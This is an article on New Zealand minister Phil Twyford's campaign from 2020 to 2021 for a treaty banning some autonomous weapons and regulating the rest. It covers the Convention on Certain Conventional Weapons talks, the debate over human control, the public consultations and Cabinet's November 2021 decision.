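# Phil Twyford and New Zealand's push for a treaty on autonomous weapons

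## Before 2021: the minister, his office and New Zealand's earlier caution

Phil Twyford (born 1963) is a New Zealand Labour Party politician who served as Minister for Disarmament and Arms Control from 6 November 2020 to 1 February 2023. In that post he moved New Zealand from having no settled policy on autonomous weapons to seeking a treaty that would ban some of them and regulate the rest. He announced the change in November 2021. Human Rights Watch, which had complained for years about New Zealand's silence on the subject, credited him with pushing the policy through.

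### The weapons, the law and the forum

Twyford defined autonomous weapons systems as weapons that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention", according to Newshub's *New Zealand Government pushes for international ban on 'killer robots'* (2021). He added that no single definition exists. His definition excludes remotely piloted drones, because a person still picks each target. Campaigners call the weapons "killer robots", and many United Nations documents use "lethal autonomous weapons systems", but New Zealand leaves out "lethal". The foreign ministry explains in the *New Zealand submission to the UN Secretary General on autonomous weapon systems* that the law of war does not formally use the term, and that its concern is with force, whether or not a system kills.

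Most of the argument is about human control, often called "meaningful human control", the idea that a person must understand, direct and answer for each use of force. States broadly accept it. The European Society of International Law's *What Level of Human Control Over Autonomous Weapon Systems is Required* records that states at United Nations talks in April 2018 repeated that humans must keep control over these weapons. But the agreement leaves open what that control involves. Human Rights Watch's 2020 survey of country positions quotes principles from the 2019 talks, under which the interaction between human and machine "may take various forms" and may come at various stages of a weapon's life. Governments can therefore read the principles as requiring anything from a soldier approving every strike to an engineer setting limits months before.

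International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, requires fighters to distinguish military targets from civilians and civilian objects. It also forbids attacks where the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Völkerrechtsblog's *A Future for International Humanitarian Law*, an essay on drones and automated weapons, adds that fighters must call off or suspend an attack once those conditions no longer hold. Human Rights Watch (2019) told a meeting of states that a machine lacks the judgment to weigh harm against advantage as a battle changes. It also argued that nobody could fairly be held responsible for a war crime the machine committed, since a commander is liable for what he knew or should have known, and a machine's behaviour may be unforeseeable. Before 2021, New Zealand's government made a version of the counterargument that using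 a weapon that cannot meet these duties is already illegal, so a new treaty may add little.

States have debated autonomous weapons mainly in Geneva, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts particular weapons, such as blinding lasers and incendiary weapons, through separate protocols. Its parties held three informal meetings on autonomous weapons between 2014 and 2016, then handed the subject to a Group of Governmental Experts, which met five times from 2017 to 2019. In August 2018 Austria, Brazil and Chile proposed that the parties start negotiating a binding instrument. The CCW works by consensus, so even one country can block what the majority wants. Peace Movement Aotearoa's *Killer robots growing support for ban but New Zealand's stance remains weak* names Russia and the United States as the main states that did so. Every five years or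 so, a Review Conference decides what the experts may work on next.

The last distinction is between a treaty, which binds the states that join it, and a political declaration, which records what governments say they intend but is not legally binding. Declarations are easier to agree on, and they can still shape what armed forces regard as normal. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, New Zealand's foreign ministry describes such voluntary initiatives as interim measures on the way to binding rules.

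### Twyford before the portfolio

Twyford came to disarmament through campaigning. He had been a journalist, a union organiser and the founding director of the aid charity Oxfam New Zealand. He entered Parliament in 2008 and spent his first three years there as Labour's spokesperson on disarmament and arms control, while the National Party was in government.

He also tried to legislate against a class of weapon in New Zealand without waiting for a treaty, well before autonomous weapons reached the United Nations. His Depleted Uranium (Prohibition) Bill would have banned from New Zealand weapons and armour made with depleted uranium, a dense, mildly radioactive metal left over from making nuclear fuel. It was a member's bill, put forward by an individual MP and not the government. It won a place on Parliament's agenda in September 2010, but MPs did not debate it until June 2012, when it failed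 on a tied vote.

In government after 2017, Twyford first worked on other issues. He was Minister of Housing until June 2019, when Prime Minister Jacinda Ardern replaced him after KiwiBuild, the state house-building programme, fell far short of its first target. He lost his seat in Cabinet after the October 2020 election, but Ardern kept him on as a minister outside Cabinet, with responsibilities for disarmament, trade and export growth, immigration and the environment. A minister outside Cabinet runs a portfolio but does not sit with the senior ministers who settle government policy. Twyford could lead on autonomous weapons and argue for a new position, but he would have to take that argument to colleagues.

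### The office and the 1987 Act

The post of disarmament minister dates from the New Zealand Nuclear Free Zone, Disarmament and Arms Control Act 1987. The Act bars nuclear-armed warships and aircraft, and nuclear-powered vessels, from New Zealand's internal waters. It also writes into domestic law the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Treaty of Rarotonga, which set up a nuclear-free zone in the South Pacific. The Prime Minister decides whether each foreign warship may enter. The disarmament minister chairs a public committee that advises the government and awards grants for peace education.

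Officials at the New Zealand Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade described all this to Twyford in their *Briefing for incoming Minister for Disarmament and Arms Control 2020* (2020). They believed that New Zealand was still the only country with a separate ministerial portfolio for disarmament, but only four ministry staff worked full time on disarmament and non-proliferation policy. Their work had to cover nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, the arms trade, landmines and all other disarmament issues.

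The National government abolished the post of disarmament minister in 2011 and gave its duties to the foreign minister. Human Rights Watch's *New Zealand sits out killer robots debate* (2015) reports that the government gave no reason, and that it also moved the disarmament ambassador back to Wellington, leaving one diplomat in Geneva to do the work. Ardern announced the post's return on 27 February 2018, in a speech in which she called North Korea the greatest challenge to global security. She gave the job to Winston Peters, her deputy and the leader of the New Zealand First party, as RNZ's *Winston Peters will hold new disarmament role* (2018) reported. Peters was already foreign minister, so one person still held both portfolios, and an under-secretary chaired the advisory committee. Twyford was the first person since 2011 to hold the disarmament portfolio without also being foreign minister.

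New Zealand had a record on conventional weapons as well as nuclear ones. It was in the core groups of states behind the treaty against anti-personnel landmines in the 1990s and the treaty against cluster munitions in the following decade. Cluster munitions are bombs or shells that scatter many small explosives, some of which don't go off at first and injure people later. Both treaties ban the weapon outright and oblige members to destroy stocks, clear contaminated land and support victims. Wellington hosted one of the negotiating conferences on cluster munitions in 2008. States negotiated both treaties outside the CCW, which the officials who briefed Twyford said had "failed to make progress on important issues over the past two decades".

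### "Listening mode"

New Zealand took no such lead on autonomous weapons. In July 2013 Murray McCully, then foreign minister, told campaigners that the government had no firm policy yet and promised to develop one. Two years later he told the *Otago Daily Times* that the technology did not yet exist. He said New Zealand would form a view with other governments once the likely impact was clearer and a line could be drawn between "automated" and "autonomous". The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *New Zealand experts weigh in* cites both statements and calls the result a "non-position".

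McCully's concern about definitions was reasonable, since states still have not settled them, but every other government could give the same reason for waiting. Robert Patman, a politics professor at the University of Otago, said at the time that New Zealand's wait-and-see approach showed why governments would not agree on a treaty if left to themselves.

New Zealand's diplomats in Geneva were equally cautious. At the first CCW meeting, in May 2014, New Zealand's representative had a page of talking points and identified human control as a subject for further legal and ethical work. At the second, in April 2015, New Zealand said it was in "listening mode" and contributed nothing of substance on the technology, the law or the ethics. Mary Wareham, a New Zealander who led arms advocacy at Human Rights Watch and coordinated the global campaign, wrote that no country with similar disarmament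 credentials had been as quiet, "except perhaps Belgium". She wondered whether the cause was overstretched diplomats or a recent speaking tour by Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist who argues that machines could be made to fight more ethically than people. Much of the record of these years comes from campaigners such as Wareham, but McCully's own statements support the main point, that New Zealand had no policy.

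The change of government in 2017 did not alter that. In early March 2019 a letter to Peters began to circulate among artificial intelligence researchers. Its text appears in the blog post *LAWS = Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2019), written by one of the signatories. About 60 people signed the letter, asking the government to take a clear stand against "weaponizing AI" and writing that weapons without meaningful human control "sit on the wrong side of a clear moral line".

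Three of them, Michael Winikoff, Stephen Cranefield and Alistair Knott, explained their reasons that July in an article for the news site Newsroom, now available from Victoria University of Wellington as *Time to take LAWS into our own hands* (2019). They argued that only a human should decide to take a life, because only a human can grasp what that means. The best-known objection is that robots might make fewer mistakes than soldiers, sparing civilians and soldiers alike. They replied that this assumes war would otherwise go on as before, with states fighting on distant battlefields. They expected swarms of small, cheap drones that one person could launch, that violent groups as well as armies could obtain, and that could pick out victims by skin colour or membership of a political party. They wanted a ban to cover weapons that cause lasting injury without killing, but to exempt existing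 defensive systems that shoot down missiles.

They cited chemical weapons as proof that bans work, saying the ban had made their use rare but had not ended it. The officials who briefed Twyford the following year also considered the chemical weapons treaty a success in many respects, but noted Syria's repeated use of the weapons since 2013.

According to the three researchers' article, the government had suggested, as a compromise, that it might be enough for a human to hold an "abort" button. They argued that it would not be, because people are poor at watching over automatic systems for long stretches and the weapon could still work alone even with the button. They added that someone who wanted it to work alone could disable the button, coerce the person holding it, or replace that person with a program that does nothing. This last objection is hard to answer because it concerns what happens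 once a weapon is no longer held by the state that designed it.

Peters had already set out the government's view in a reply to the Aotearoa New Zealand Campaign to Stop Killer Robots on 16 April 2019. "Our view is that international law already sets limits" on such weapons, he wrote, in a passage Peace Movement Aotearoa later quoted. He shared the campaigners' goal of keeping humans in control but did not take up their call for a new treaty. New Zealand would instead use existing law to ensure there would "always be meaningful human control over weapons incorporating autonomy".

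Foreign ministry officials went further than Peters two weeks later. On 2 May 2019 they told Parliament's foreign affairs committee that international law already implicitly banned fully autonomous weapons. They said New Zealand was pushing to make the ban explicit but that consensus on definitions was hard to reach, as RNZ's *MPs urged to take strong stance on killer robots* (2019) reported. The weakness of an implicit ban is that each state must judge for itself which weapons it covers, and a government that wants a weapon has an incentive to decide that the weapon is legal.

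Wareham told the same committee that New Zealand should lead the negotiation of a treaty and that Peters, as the world's only disarmament minister, should front it. When a reporter asked him about this, Peters refused to give an off-the-cuff answer to such a serious question and offered to supply a paper. Ron Mark, the defence minister, said that he and the government were uncomfortable with machines making life-or-death decisions, but he asked what would count as an autonomous killing device, since he understood that some were already on sale in New Zealand for killing pests.

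By August 2020 Human Rights Watch had counted 97 countries with public views on these weapons, 30 of which wanted a ban. New Zealand had attended all eight CCW meetings and was not one of the 30.

### What Twyford took on

Officials wrote little about autonomous weapons in the briefing they gave Twyford in November 2020. They noted that the CCW was considering the weapons and "remains constrained by the requirement for consensus". They also reported that the major powers were reluctant to accept new disarmament commitments of any kind. Those powers and their close allies were resisting even a political declaration on explosive weapons in populated areas (the shelling and bombing of towns), though it would only restate existing law.

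Twyford nevertheless named three new priorities early in his term: explosive weapons in populated areas, autonomous weapons and outer space. New Zealand already belonged to the core group of states promoting the declaration on explosive weapons, but it still had no national policy on autonomous weapons, which McCully had promised in 2013.

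## 2021: Twyford's case for human control and the public consultation

Twyford spent most of 2021 arguing in public for a policy the government did not yet have. While foreign ministry officials drafted it, he discussed the subject with universities, technology companies and campaigners, and at a conference hosted by Austria.

Twyford began with students and academics. On 31 March he spoke at the University of Canterbury, at an hour-long event hosted by the university, the ministry and a local peace organisation. The Disarmament Security Centre's *Invitation to Event with Hon Phil Twyford* (2021) listed topics "from the nuclear ban to autonomous weapons". It also listed Jeremy Moses as a speaker, an international relations scholar who published a sceptical assessment of Twyford's prospects that August. In April Twyford addressed a symposium of New Zealand and foreign experts, according to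 Human Rights Watch. He also led a discussion at Victoria University of Wellington. The university's *Working together for disarmament* advertised it partly on the ground that young New Zealanders' views on disarmament were "not well known".

By May, Twyford was saying that fully autonomous weapons create "the potential for a continuous global battlefield" and promising to build an alliance of countries seeking a binding instrument "prohibiting and regulating unacceptable autonomous weapons systems". *Should Australia be LAWSless* (2021), an Australian commentary in The Strategist, quoted the statement as support for an outright ban and added New Zealand to the 30 states that wanted one. Twyford's words do not support that reading, because an outright ban would leave no weapons to regulate, and "unacceptable" implies that he found some autonomous weapons acceptable.

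Twyford was more explicit in a lecture at the University of Otago later that month. Currie (2021) covered the lecture for the student magazine *Critic* in *Peace-loving Professor Pans Parliamentarian for Lukewarm Take on KILLER ROBOTS*. He said the government opposed all autonomous weapons in principle but would have to compromise in practice, though there was "a line which shouldn't be crossed".

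### Where he drew the line

On 10 August Twyford wrote on Twitter that "weapons without human control are unconscionable." He did not describe the control as "meaningful" there or in his May statement, although campaigners nearly always do and Winston Peters had in 2019. The minute of ministers' November decision, New Zealand Cabinet's *Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2021), refers instead to "sufficient human control or oversight". "Oversight" is looser than "control" because it could cover a person who only watches a weapon and can switch it off. That is close to the "abort" button that Michael Winikoff and other AI researchers had rejected in 2019.

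Under Twyford's definition, a person does not choose each target of an autonomous weapon, so requiring that level of control would have meant banning all such weapons. He wanted to ban some and regulate others, so he must have accepted that people can exercise control in other ways, for instance by limiting in advance what a weapon may attack, where and for how long. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva body that promotes the law of war, recommended limits of this sort in May 2021, but Twyford's public remarks on how much control was enough were much less specific.

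### Whom the government consulted

Twyford and his officials met members of the AI Forum, a technology industry association, at an evening event in Auckland on 21 June. The speakers were Twyford and Katy Donnelly, who led the ministry's work on autonomous weapons. The invitation, NZTech's *Forming New Zealand's policy approach to autonomous weapons systems*, credited Twyford with speeding up the policy work but warned that regulation "could unintentionally harm innovation or industry". It asked companies whether regulation could affect their own technology, which weapons the policy should cover, what degree of human control was ethically acceptable, and how to keep New Zealand inventions from doing harm abroad. Developers knew better than most people what their products could become, but they also had a commercial interest in a narrow definition of autonomous weapons.

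Twyford told the Austrian conference in September that the policy process also included the military and the technology sector, and that he wanted an "all of government" position from which to push for binding rules. In November the campaign's coordinator, Edwina Hughes, welcomed the finished policy and said she was impressed by the effort that had gone into winning agreement across government, according to Scoop's *NZ Killer Robots Policy Welcome At Critical Juncture*.

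Twyford was careful to keep disarmament separate from the question of New Zealand's own forces. When *Critic* asked him at Otago how he would pursue disarmament at home, he replied, "My role is purely international." He added that the military was an important part of New Zealand's place in the world and that no one was rethinking "those military fundamentals". Richard Jackson, who directed the university's peace studies centre, told Currie this was disappointing, because armed forces were costly to maintain and irrelevant to threats such as climate change, pandemics and terrorism. Twyford answered this kind of criticism at more length in a speech on a military base, published in *Advocating for peace* (Twyford, 2023). He said people had repeatedly asked him why a country with strong views on disarmament had a defence force at all, and that he saw no contradiction between having modern armed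 forces and working for peace. This is a reasonable reply to a pacifist, but it does not settle whether New Zealand should restrict autonomous weapons within its own borders, as the campaign wanted.

Twyford could also get advice from the Public Advisory Committee on Disarmament and Arms Control, the standing expert body that the 1987 Act created and the minister chairs. Kennedy Graham, director of the New Zealand Centre for Global Studies, was a member from 2019 to 2021. His priorities differed somewhat from Twyford's. In a speech at a committee webinar on 1 December 2021, published as Graham (2021) in *Nuclear Disarmament and Non-Proliferation*, he called nuclear disarmament the most important security issue.

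The committee's appointed members made a submission to Parliament supporting the campaign's petition for a treaty on autonomous weapons and a ban on them in New Zealand law, according to Scoop's *Killer Robots*, a statement by the campaign. But the committee and the campaign came to have some people in common. By October 2022 Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch was the committee's deputy chair, as PACDAC's *Submission from appointed members of the Public Advisory Committee on Disarmament* (2022) shows, and Peace Movement Aotearoa's *Space Policy Review Consultation Submission Form* mentions that its coordinator, Hughes, was a member of the committee. The committee's support for the petition is therefore weak evidence of what people outside the disarmament movement thought.

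The ministry had better evidence of public opinion from a survey it commissioned to inform the policy. The polling company Colmar Brunton questioned 2,000 people. Human Rights Watch reported that 72 percent opposed the use of autonomous weapons systems, including 81 percent of women and 62 percent of men. Opponents outnumbered supporters in every age, ethnic, regional, income and education group.

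A random sample of that size has a margin of error of about two percentage points, so the majority is not in doubt. It is less clear what the majority wanted the government to do. Twyford's definition includes some defensive systems that already shoot down incoming missiles, and people who dislike the idea of killer robots may not object to those. The result gave Twyford public backing to act, but little help in deciding which weapons to ban.

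### The August dialogue and its sceptics

In August Twyford hosted the "Dialogue on Autonomous Weapons Systems and Human Control" at Parliament, with speakers from the New Zealand Red Cross, Human Rights Watch and other groups. He warned of warfare "delegated to machines" and cited a recent survey, probably the ministry's own, as proof of public support for a ban or limits. He conceded that making policy on these weapons was complicated. Wareham has argued that New Zealand's leadership could be "a total catalyst for action".

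Moses and two colleagues at Canterbury, Geoffrey Ford and Sian Troath, were less hopeful. In an article for The Conversation that month, which RNZ (2021) republished, they wrote that Twyford's statements wavered "between bullish and reserved" and gave two reasons for this.

One obstacle was New Zealand's military partners. The United States and Australia were investing heavily in robotics and autonomy, partly so that their forces could coordinate more closely on the battlefield. If New Zealand led a movement to ban or regulate such systems, its forces might be excluded from joint exercises that used them. The academics doubted that the foreign and defence ministries would risk this while New Zealand was already under pressure to take a harder line on China. The allies' public positions support their view. The Strategist reported that Australia considered a treaty premature while states could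 not agree on a definition, and wanted to field its own defensive autonomous systems. The United States also called a ban premature, and Britain said one could be "counterproductive".

The academics' second reason was financial, since New Zealand companies and universities work on computer vision, robotics and swarm coordination, which a foreign military could build into a weapon. New Zealanders were already arguing about Rocket Lab, an American-owned company that launches US military payloads from New Zealand. The three academics wanted the government to review relevant domestic research, find out what its allies were likely to deploy, and be more open about its talks with industry and defence partners.

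They concluded that public opinion was unlikely to shift the government from its "conservative and watchful position", and that hopes of another "anti-nuclear moment" were premature. This was too pessimistic, since Cabinet backed a treaty within three months. They were more accurate about what that support would have to accommodate. When the government announced the policy, its stated aims included keeping the technology sector free to pursue peaceful uses of AI, according to the text published by Inside Government. In March 2025, the RNZ reporter Phil Pennington wrote that caveats in Cabinet's decision had left room for the Defence Force to stay able to operate alongside US and Australian forces and equipment.

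### Twyford's arguments at the Vienna conference

Twyford made his fullest case at an online conference on keeping human control over autonomous weapons, which Austria hosted on 15 and 16 September 2021. He joined the opening panel with the Austrian foreign minister, Alexander Schallenberg, the United Nations disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, and Gilles Carbonnier, vice president of the ICRC. Acheson and Pytlak (2021) give the most detailed account in *Austria's conference on autonomous weapons offers bold support for a ban*. They favour a ban and mostly paraphrase the speakers. Article 36, a British group that also campaigns for new rules, confirms in *International law and safeguarding human control* (2021) that Twyford and Schallenberg both called for action towards new law.

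Twyford described autonomous weapons as an emerging moral issue of the age, repeating the argument he had made at Parliament a month before that people should not hand the decision to kill to a machine. Australia's government argued that military AI could improve safety and reduce risk, but if delegating the decision is itself wrong, it remains wrong however accurate the weapon is. This reasoning would rule out more than Twyford wanted, because it applies to every weapon that chooses human targets for itself, including one that is predictable and well supervised. He had already said at Otago that he would compromise. Carbonnier offered the panel a way to turn the moral claim into a rule. "Targeting humans amounts to death by algorithm," he said, and the ICRC therefore wanted to ban autonomous weapons that target people. It also wanted to ban those whose effects nobody can understand, predict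 or explain, and to regulate the rest. Such rules would outlaw the machines people find abhorrent and could still allow a predictable system that intercepts missiles.

The moderator asked Twyford why New Zealand had a disarmament minister. He pointed to ordinary New Zealanders' long history of campaigning against nuclear weapons. That history gave him standing with other governments, but it is an awkward model for his work on autonomous weapons in 2021. New Zealand became nuclear-free by changing its own law without waiting for a treaty, and the United States suspended its security guarantee in 1986 over the nuclear-free policy. On autonomous weapons, Twyford was seeking international rules first, and the government was trying not to upset the United States.

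The anti-nuclear movement could also point to people whom nuclear weapons had hurt. Twyford told the United Nations that year that nuclear testing had "devastated communities and ecosystems" in the Pacific for decades (MFAT, *76th Session of the UN General Assembly*). Autonomous weapons had done nothing comparable in the region. Nakamitsu described another difference on the panel, which was that only a few states possess nuclear weapons, whereas private companies develop the technology behind autonomous weapons and many others can obtain it.

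Twyford's next precedent was the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel landmines, which he called an "extraordinary act of moral leadership". He acknowledged that the great military powers were already developing autonomous weapons and did not want to give up the advantage. The landmine treaty is evidence that other states can go ahead without them, since most of the world joined it even though the United States, Russia and China never did. Landmines also resemble autonomous weapons in that they explode without anyone deciding to kill the person who steps on them.

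The comparison with landmines is weaker in other respects. By the 1990s landmines had been maiming civilians for decades, and survivors and surgeons could describe the injuries to governments. Campaigners against autonomous weapons had to rely mainly on predictions of harm. The nearest equivalents in use were loitering munitions, armed drones that circle while searching for a target, which fighters had used in Libya and Nagorno-Karabakh from 2020. Human Rights Watch (2024) itself says that human operators still decide on and supervise the targets of these weapons. Soldiers can also count, dig up and destroy mines. Elisabeth Hoffberger-Pippan, a German legal expert, told the Vienna conference that autonomous weapons are combinations of systems rather than a single platform, which makes them hard even to define.

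The ban on blinding laser weapons is a closer match on timing, since states agreed to it in 1995, before any army had used the weapons widely. But they did so within the CCW, with the major powers' consent. Twyford could therefore cite one treaty made without the major powers and another made before the weapon was widely used, but neither met both conditions.

His last argument was that governments should not wait. He warned of a "new political economy" in which the technology becomes tied to powerful states' military and economic interests, which would resist any attempt by other governments and the public to write rules. This is a direct reply to the Australian view that a treaty is premature. If those interests grow while diplomats argue over definitions, agreement becomes harder. Richard Moyes of Article 36 told the conference that states did not need a definition before negotiating.

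The Canterbury academics' article suggests that the interests Twyford feared were already established, in New Zealand as well as in the large powers. Twyford also did not fully follow his own reasoning, because he told the panel he would like to give the CCW every possible opportunity for progress, although its consensus rule gave a veto to the states he was warning about.

### The petition

The Aotearoa New Zealand Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of 11 organisations, had been collecting signatures since 10 December 2020, a month after Twyford took office. Its petition asked Parliament to prohibit the development, production and use of lethal autonomous weapons in New Zealand, and to urge the government to support negotiations on a treaty "to retain meaningful human control over the use of force". Twyford already agreed in substance with the call for a treaty, but the domestic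 ban went beyond the "purely international" role he had described at Otago.

The campaign presented the petition to Twyford over Zoom at the end of September because the Delta variant of Covid-19 had reached New Zealand. In a speech printed in Christian World Service's *CWS supports petition to stop killer robots* (2021), Murray Overton, who ran the aid agency, asked the government to seek a treaty through its diplomats and to ban the weapons at home. The petition reached Parliament on 30 September. A select committee first heard the campaigners in person in April 2022, after Cabinet had made its decision.

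## November 2021: what Cabinet agreed and what the announcement meant

Less than seven weeks after the campaign's petition reached Parliament, Twyford took his policy paper to the Cabinet External Relations and Security Committee, a group of ministers that handles foreign affairs and defence and reports to the full Cabinet. Jacinda Ardern chaired the committee's meeting on 16 November 2021. Twyford had no seat in Cabinet, but he attended the meeting along with six other ministers and could argue for the paper himself. The full Cabinet confirmed the committee's decision before the end of the month, in minute CAB-21-MIN-0482.

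Twyford announced the policy on 30 November, in a statement that Inside Government published in full. He acknowledged that fully autonomous weapons did not yet seem to be in use on the battlefield, but called a future in which people let machines decide to take a human life "abhorrent and inconsistent with New Zealand's interests and values". Newshub reported that he promised to work with "friends and allies" to prevent it. However, Australia, New Zealand's only formal ally, considered a treaty premature.

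Ministers agreed to seek a ban on some autonomous weapons and rules for the others, and their definition of these weapons included some that never fire at people. Some accounts made the policy sound simpler. RNZ's *Government keen to play lead role in banning and regulating killer robots* (2021) began with a treaty "banning the use of killer robots" and described the robots as able to select and kill people. Human Rights Watch (2021) wrote at one point of a "decision to commit to a ban".

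### What ministers agreed

The committee's minute lists points that ministers "noted", which are only put on record, and points that they "agreed" to, which commit the government. Ministers noted the definition that Twyford used in public. They also noted that autonomy lies on a spectrum, from "existing acceptable systems" to future weapons meant to operate completely outside human control, and that the risks generally grow with the degree of autonomy. Because ministers already accepted some weapons that met the definition, a total ban was out of the question before they reached the policy itself.

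Ministers also noted that some autonomous weapons offered military benefits and that New Zealand's close military partners were pursuing them, but that unregulated future weapons posed serious legal, ethical and security risks.

They then agreed that new rules were urgently needed on both the development and the use of autonomous weapons. China at the time supported a narrower ban, on using the weapons but not on developing or producing them, according to a Washington Post report carried by The Nation Thailand. Twyford's announcement left out one of the New Zealand ministers' reasons for wanting rules, which was that rules would "enable the realisation" of the weapons' "potential military benefits". This is a respectable argument, but very different from calling something "abhorrent". Presumably, armed forces hesitate to buy a weapon that may turn out to be illegal, and with clear limits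 they would know what they can safely field.

New Zealand would advocate a legally binding instrument. It would also support interim steps such as guidelines, declarations or norms, provided these did not hinder a later treaty. This was a change from 2019, when Winston Peters answered campaigners by pointing to the limits in existing law. Officials set out the reasons more fully in the Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade's *New Zealand submission to the Secretary-General of the United Nations* (2024). They accepted that international humanitarian law covers every weapon, but doubted that every autonomous weapon could comply with it. Their doubts about proportionality and legal responsibility resembled those Human Rights Watch had raised in 2019.

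Most importantly, Cabinet agreed that New Zealand would seek an express prohibition on autonomous weapons "not sufficiently predictable or controllable to meet legal or ethical requirements". For all other autonomous weapons, it would seek controls or positive obligations, meaning duties to take certain actions, to ensure "sufficient human control or oversight" throughout the weapon's life. Ministers expected the controls to vary with the degree of autonomy.

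The clause does not specify whether a weapon must fail on both predictability and control or only one, or how much of either is sufficient. The two are different properties. A crew may know exactly what a weapon will do but be unable to stop it after launch, or may be able to switch it off at any moment without knowing what it will do next.

Ministers also agreed to support stronger weapons reviews, the checks by which a state decides whether it could lawfully use a new weapon. A 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires them. In 2024, the New Zealand Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade rejected the argument that careful reviews make a treaty unnecessary. It said that states share no common standard for reviews and need not publish the results, and that a review may not reveal how an autonomous weapon will behave on a particular occasion.

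The remaining clauses deal with where to negotiate. At the Review Conference in December, New Zealand would seek a "forward-leaning mandate" for the CCW's expert group, which could have meant a mandate to negotiate a treaty or one for more ambitious discussions. In her statement on the day of the announcement, published by Scoop, Edwina Hughes of the New Zealand campaign went further and called on New Zealand to help prepare a proposal for a mandate to negotiate a treaty.

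Ministers agreed to seek a leading role in a coalition of states, experts and civil society groups, which could work in the CCW or in "any other credible fora that emerge". Human Rights Watch welcomed this openness to other forums because it thought the CCW, after eight years of inconclusive talks, had "served its time as an incubator". It preferred a separate negotiation like those that produced the landmine and cluster munitions treaties, with the United Nations General Assembly as the alternative. Mary Wareham told The Washington Post that New Zealand could not lead alone but could have a big impact as part of a core group with a plan.

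Finally, ministers noted that officials had set up an informal working group across agencies to work out the details. The New Zealand Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade later added eight people from outside government, who would meet officials from the ministry, the police and the armed forces on four days a year. Two of them, Michael Winikoff and Alistair Knott, had criticised the government's earlier thinking on how much human control a weapon needs, arguing in 2019 that a human with an "abort" button was not enough.

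### Why Cabinet did not back a total ban

Diplomats call this kind of policy a two-tier approach. In a later statement to the Geneva expert group, the New Zealand Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade used the term and welcomed other states' growing support for the idea. The ministry wanted to prohibit weapons that cannot operate within the law of war, including any whose effects people cannot anticipate or control, and to regulate weapons that can operate within it.

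In their 2024 submission, officials gave two reasons for stopping short of a total ban. They said that weapons that satisfy legal and ethical requirements "may offer legitimate military benefits", and that a blanket ban would not be constructive or win broad support "at this time". The second reason is tactical and could lapse once enough other states wanted a total ban, but the first would still apply however many did.

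A total ban would have been easier to apply. An army that keeps anti-personnel mines for use breaches the landmine treaty, however reliable the mines are. Under Cabinet's approach, an aircraft's legality might depend on which version of its software it ran, or on whether it was flying over open sea or a town. Each government would also be the first to judge its own weapons, as it was under the implicit ban that officials had described in 2019. Much would depend on how precisely a treaty defined the test and whether it required states to show their evidence.

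### Three weapons under Cabinet's test

The following illustration, which is not the government's own, applies Cabinet's policy to three weapons, one real and two imagined.

The real one is the Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that defends a ship against incoming missiles. Asked about its use of artificial intelligence and autonomous weapons, the New Zealand Defence Force (2025) said the Phalanx was the only autonomous weapons system it employed. Some of the navy's ships carry it, and it has been in service for decades. A missile can arrive too fast for a sailor to aim and fire, so the gun has an automatic mode in which it detects, tracks and shoots without an order, and this puts it within the definition. But it defends only the space around one ship, it searches for objects that move like missiles, and the crew decide when to turn it on, so it is about as predictable and controllable as an autonomous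 weapon can be. Cabinet's policy would permit it, subject to rules such as when a captain may use the automatic mode and what to do if a civilian aircraft is near.

A hypothetical sentry gun on the edge of a fenced military zone always fires at anyone who crosses a marked line and does nothing else, and a guard can switch it off. Its users can predict and control it as well as sailors can the Phalanx. It might still be unlawful, because it would have to distinguish a soldier from a child who has climbed the fence, and recognise a soldier who is wounded or surrendering, whom nobody may attack. Officials wrote in 2024 that a fighter can become protected in this way very quickly, and that recognising it takes detailed judgement of the context. If the zone were so remote and the sensors so good that these mistakes did not happen, the legal objection would no longer apply. The remaining objection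 would be that a machine had picked out a human being and killed him.

The third weapon is a group of drones that searches a wide area for armoured vehicles to attack and changes how it identifies them as it learns. Its users cannot foresee what it will strike or where. Cabinet's policy would ban it, even if all the vehicles it was built to find were empty.

The policy clearly bans the imagined drones, which target machines, but may allow the imagined sentry gun, which targets people. Yet Twyford's moral argument applies more clearly to the gun than to the drones, because he objected to machines deciding to kill, however well they do it.

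The words "or ethical" in Cabinet's test might mean that the sentry gun is banned. If it is always unethical for a machine to select a human target, no such machine can be predictable enough to pass. But the words could equally mean that ethics only helps decide how predictable a weapon must be, in which case a fully predictable gun passes. Ministers did not list the ethical requirements they had in mind, and the 2024 submission did not settle the question. It said that "views differ" on replacing human decisions with algorithms, and described the weapons to ban as ones that cannot comply with the law "and" fail to meet ethical requirements. Read literally, that is narrower than Cabinet's "legal or ethical", though it may just be loose drafting.

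### What campaigners wanted added

Hughes welcomed the policy, but her first objection was to the same gap. The policy would ban unpredictable and uncontrollable weapons but did not mention weapons that target people. She called a ban on those weapons "absolutely essential" if the purpose was to stop machines from attacking humans. The international campaign and the Red Cross also wanted this ban, along with a general duty to maintain meaningful human control over the use of force.

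Twyford replied that the policy was a starting point. The minute partly supports him, since ministers had agreed to help identify "appropriately nuanced prohibitions", in the plural, and New Zealand could still propose another. But the 2024 submission, written after a new government had reaffirmed the policy, still did not propose a ban on weapons that target people.

Hughes also worried about interim measures. She expected "aggressive states" that saw military advantage in the weapons to encourage guidelines and declarations to delay anything binding. Twyford answered that declarations can rally states behind a cause, and he had some grounds for this, as New Zealand was already helping to promote one on explosive weapons in towns and cities. The effect of a declaration depends on who writes it and why. Treaty supporters can use one to form a group and commit it to a next step, while a text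 from a country that opposes a treaty can let governments sign something and feel that they have dealt with the subject. The declaration on military AI that New Zealand endorsed in early 2024 came from the United States, which had called a ban premature. New Zealand described it as a step towards binding rules, but the United States may not have seen it that way.

The third dispute was over whether New Zealand should pass its own law. The campaign's petition had asked Parliament for one, and Hughes argued that New Zealand "does not need to wait for international action", since a treaty would take years to negotiate and adopt. Golriz Ghahraman, a Green Party MP, also wanted domestic legislation. Human Rights Watch thought the proposal deserved support from all parties and that a New Zealand law would give momentum to efforts abroad. Twyford put international action first but did not rule out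 a domestic law.

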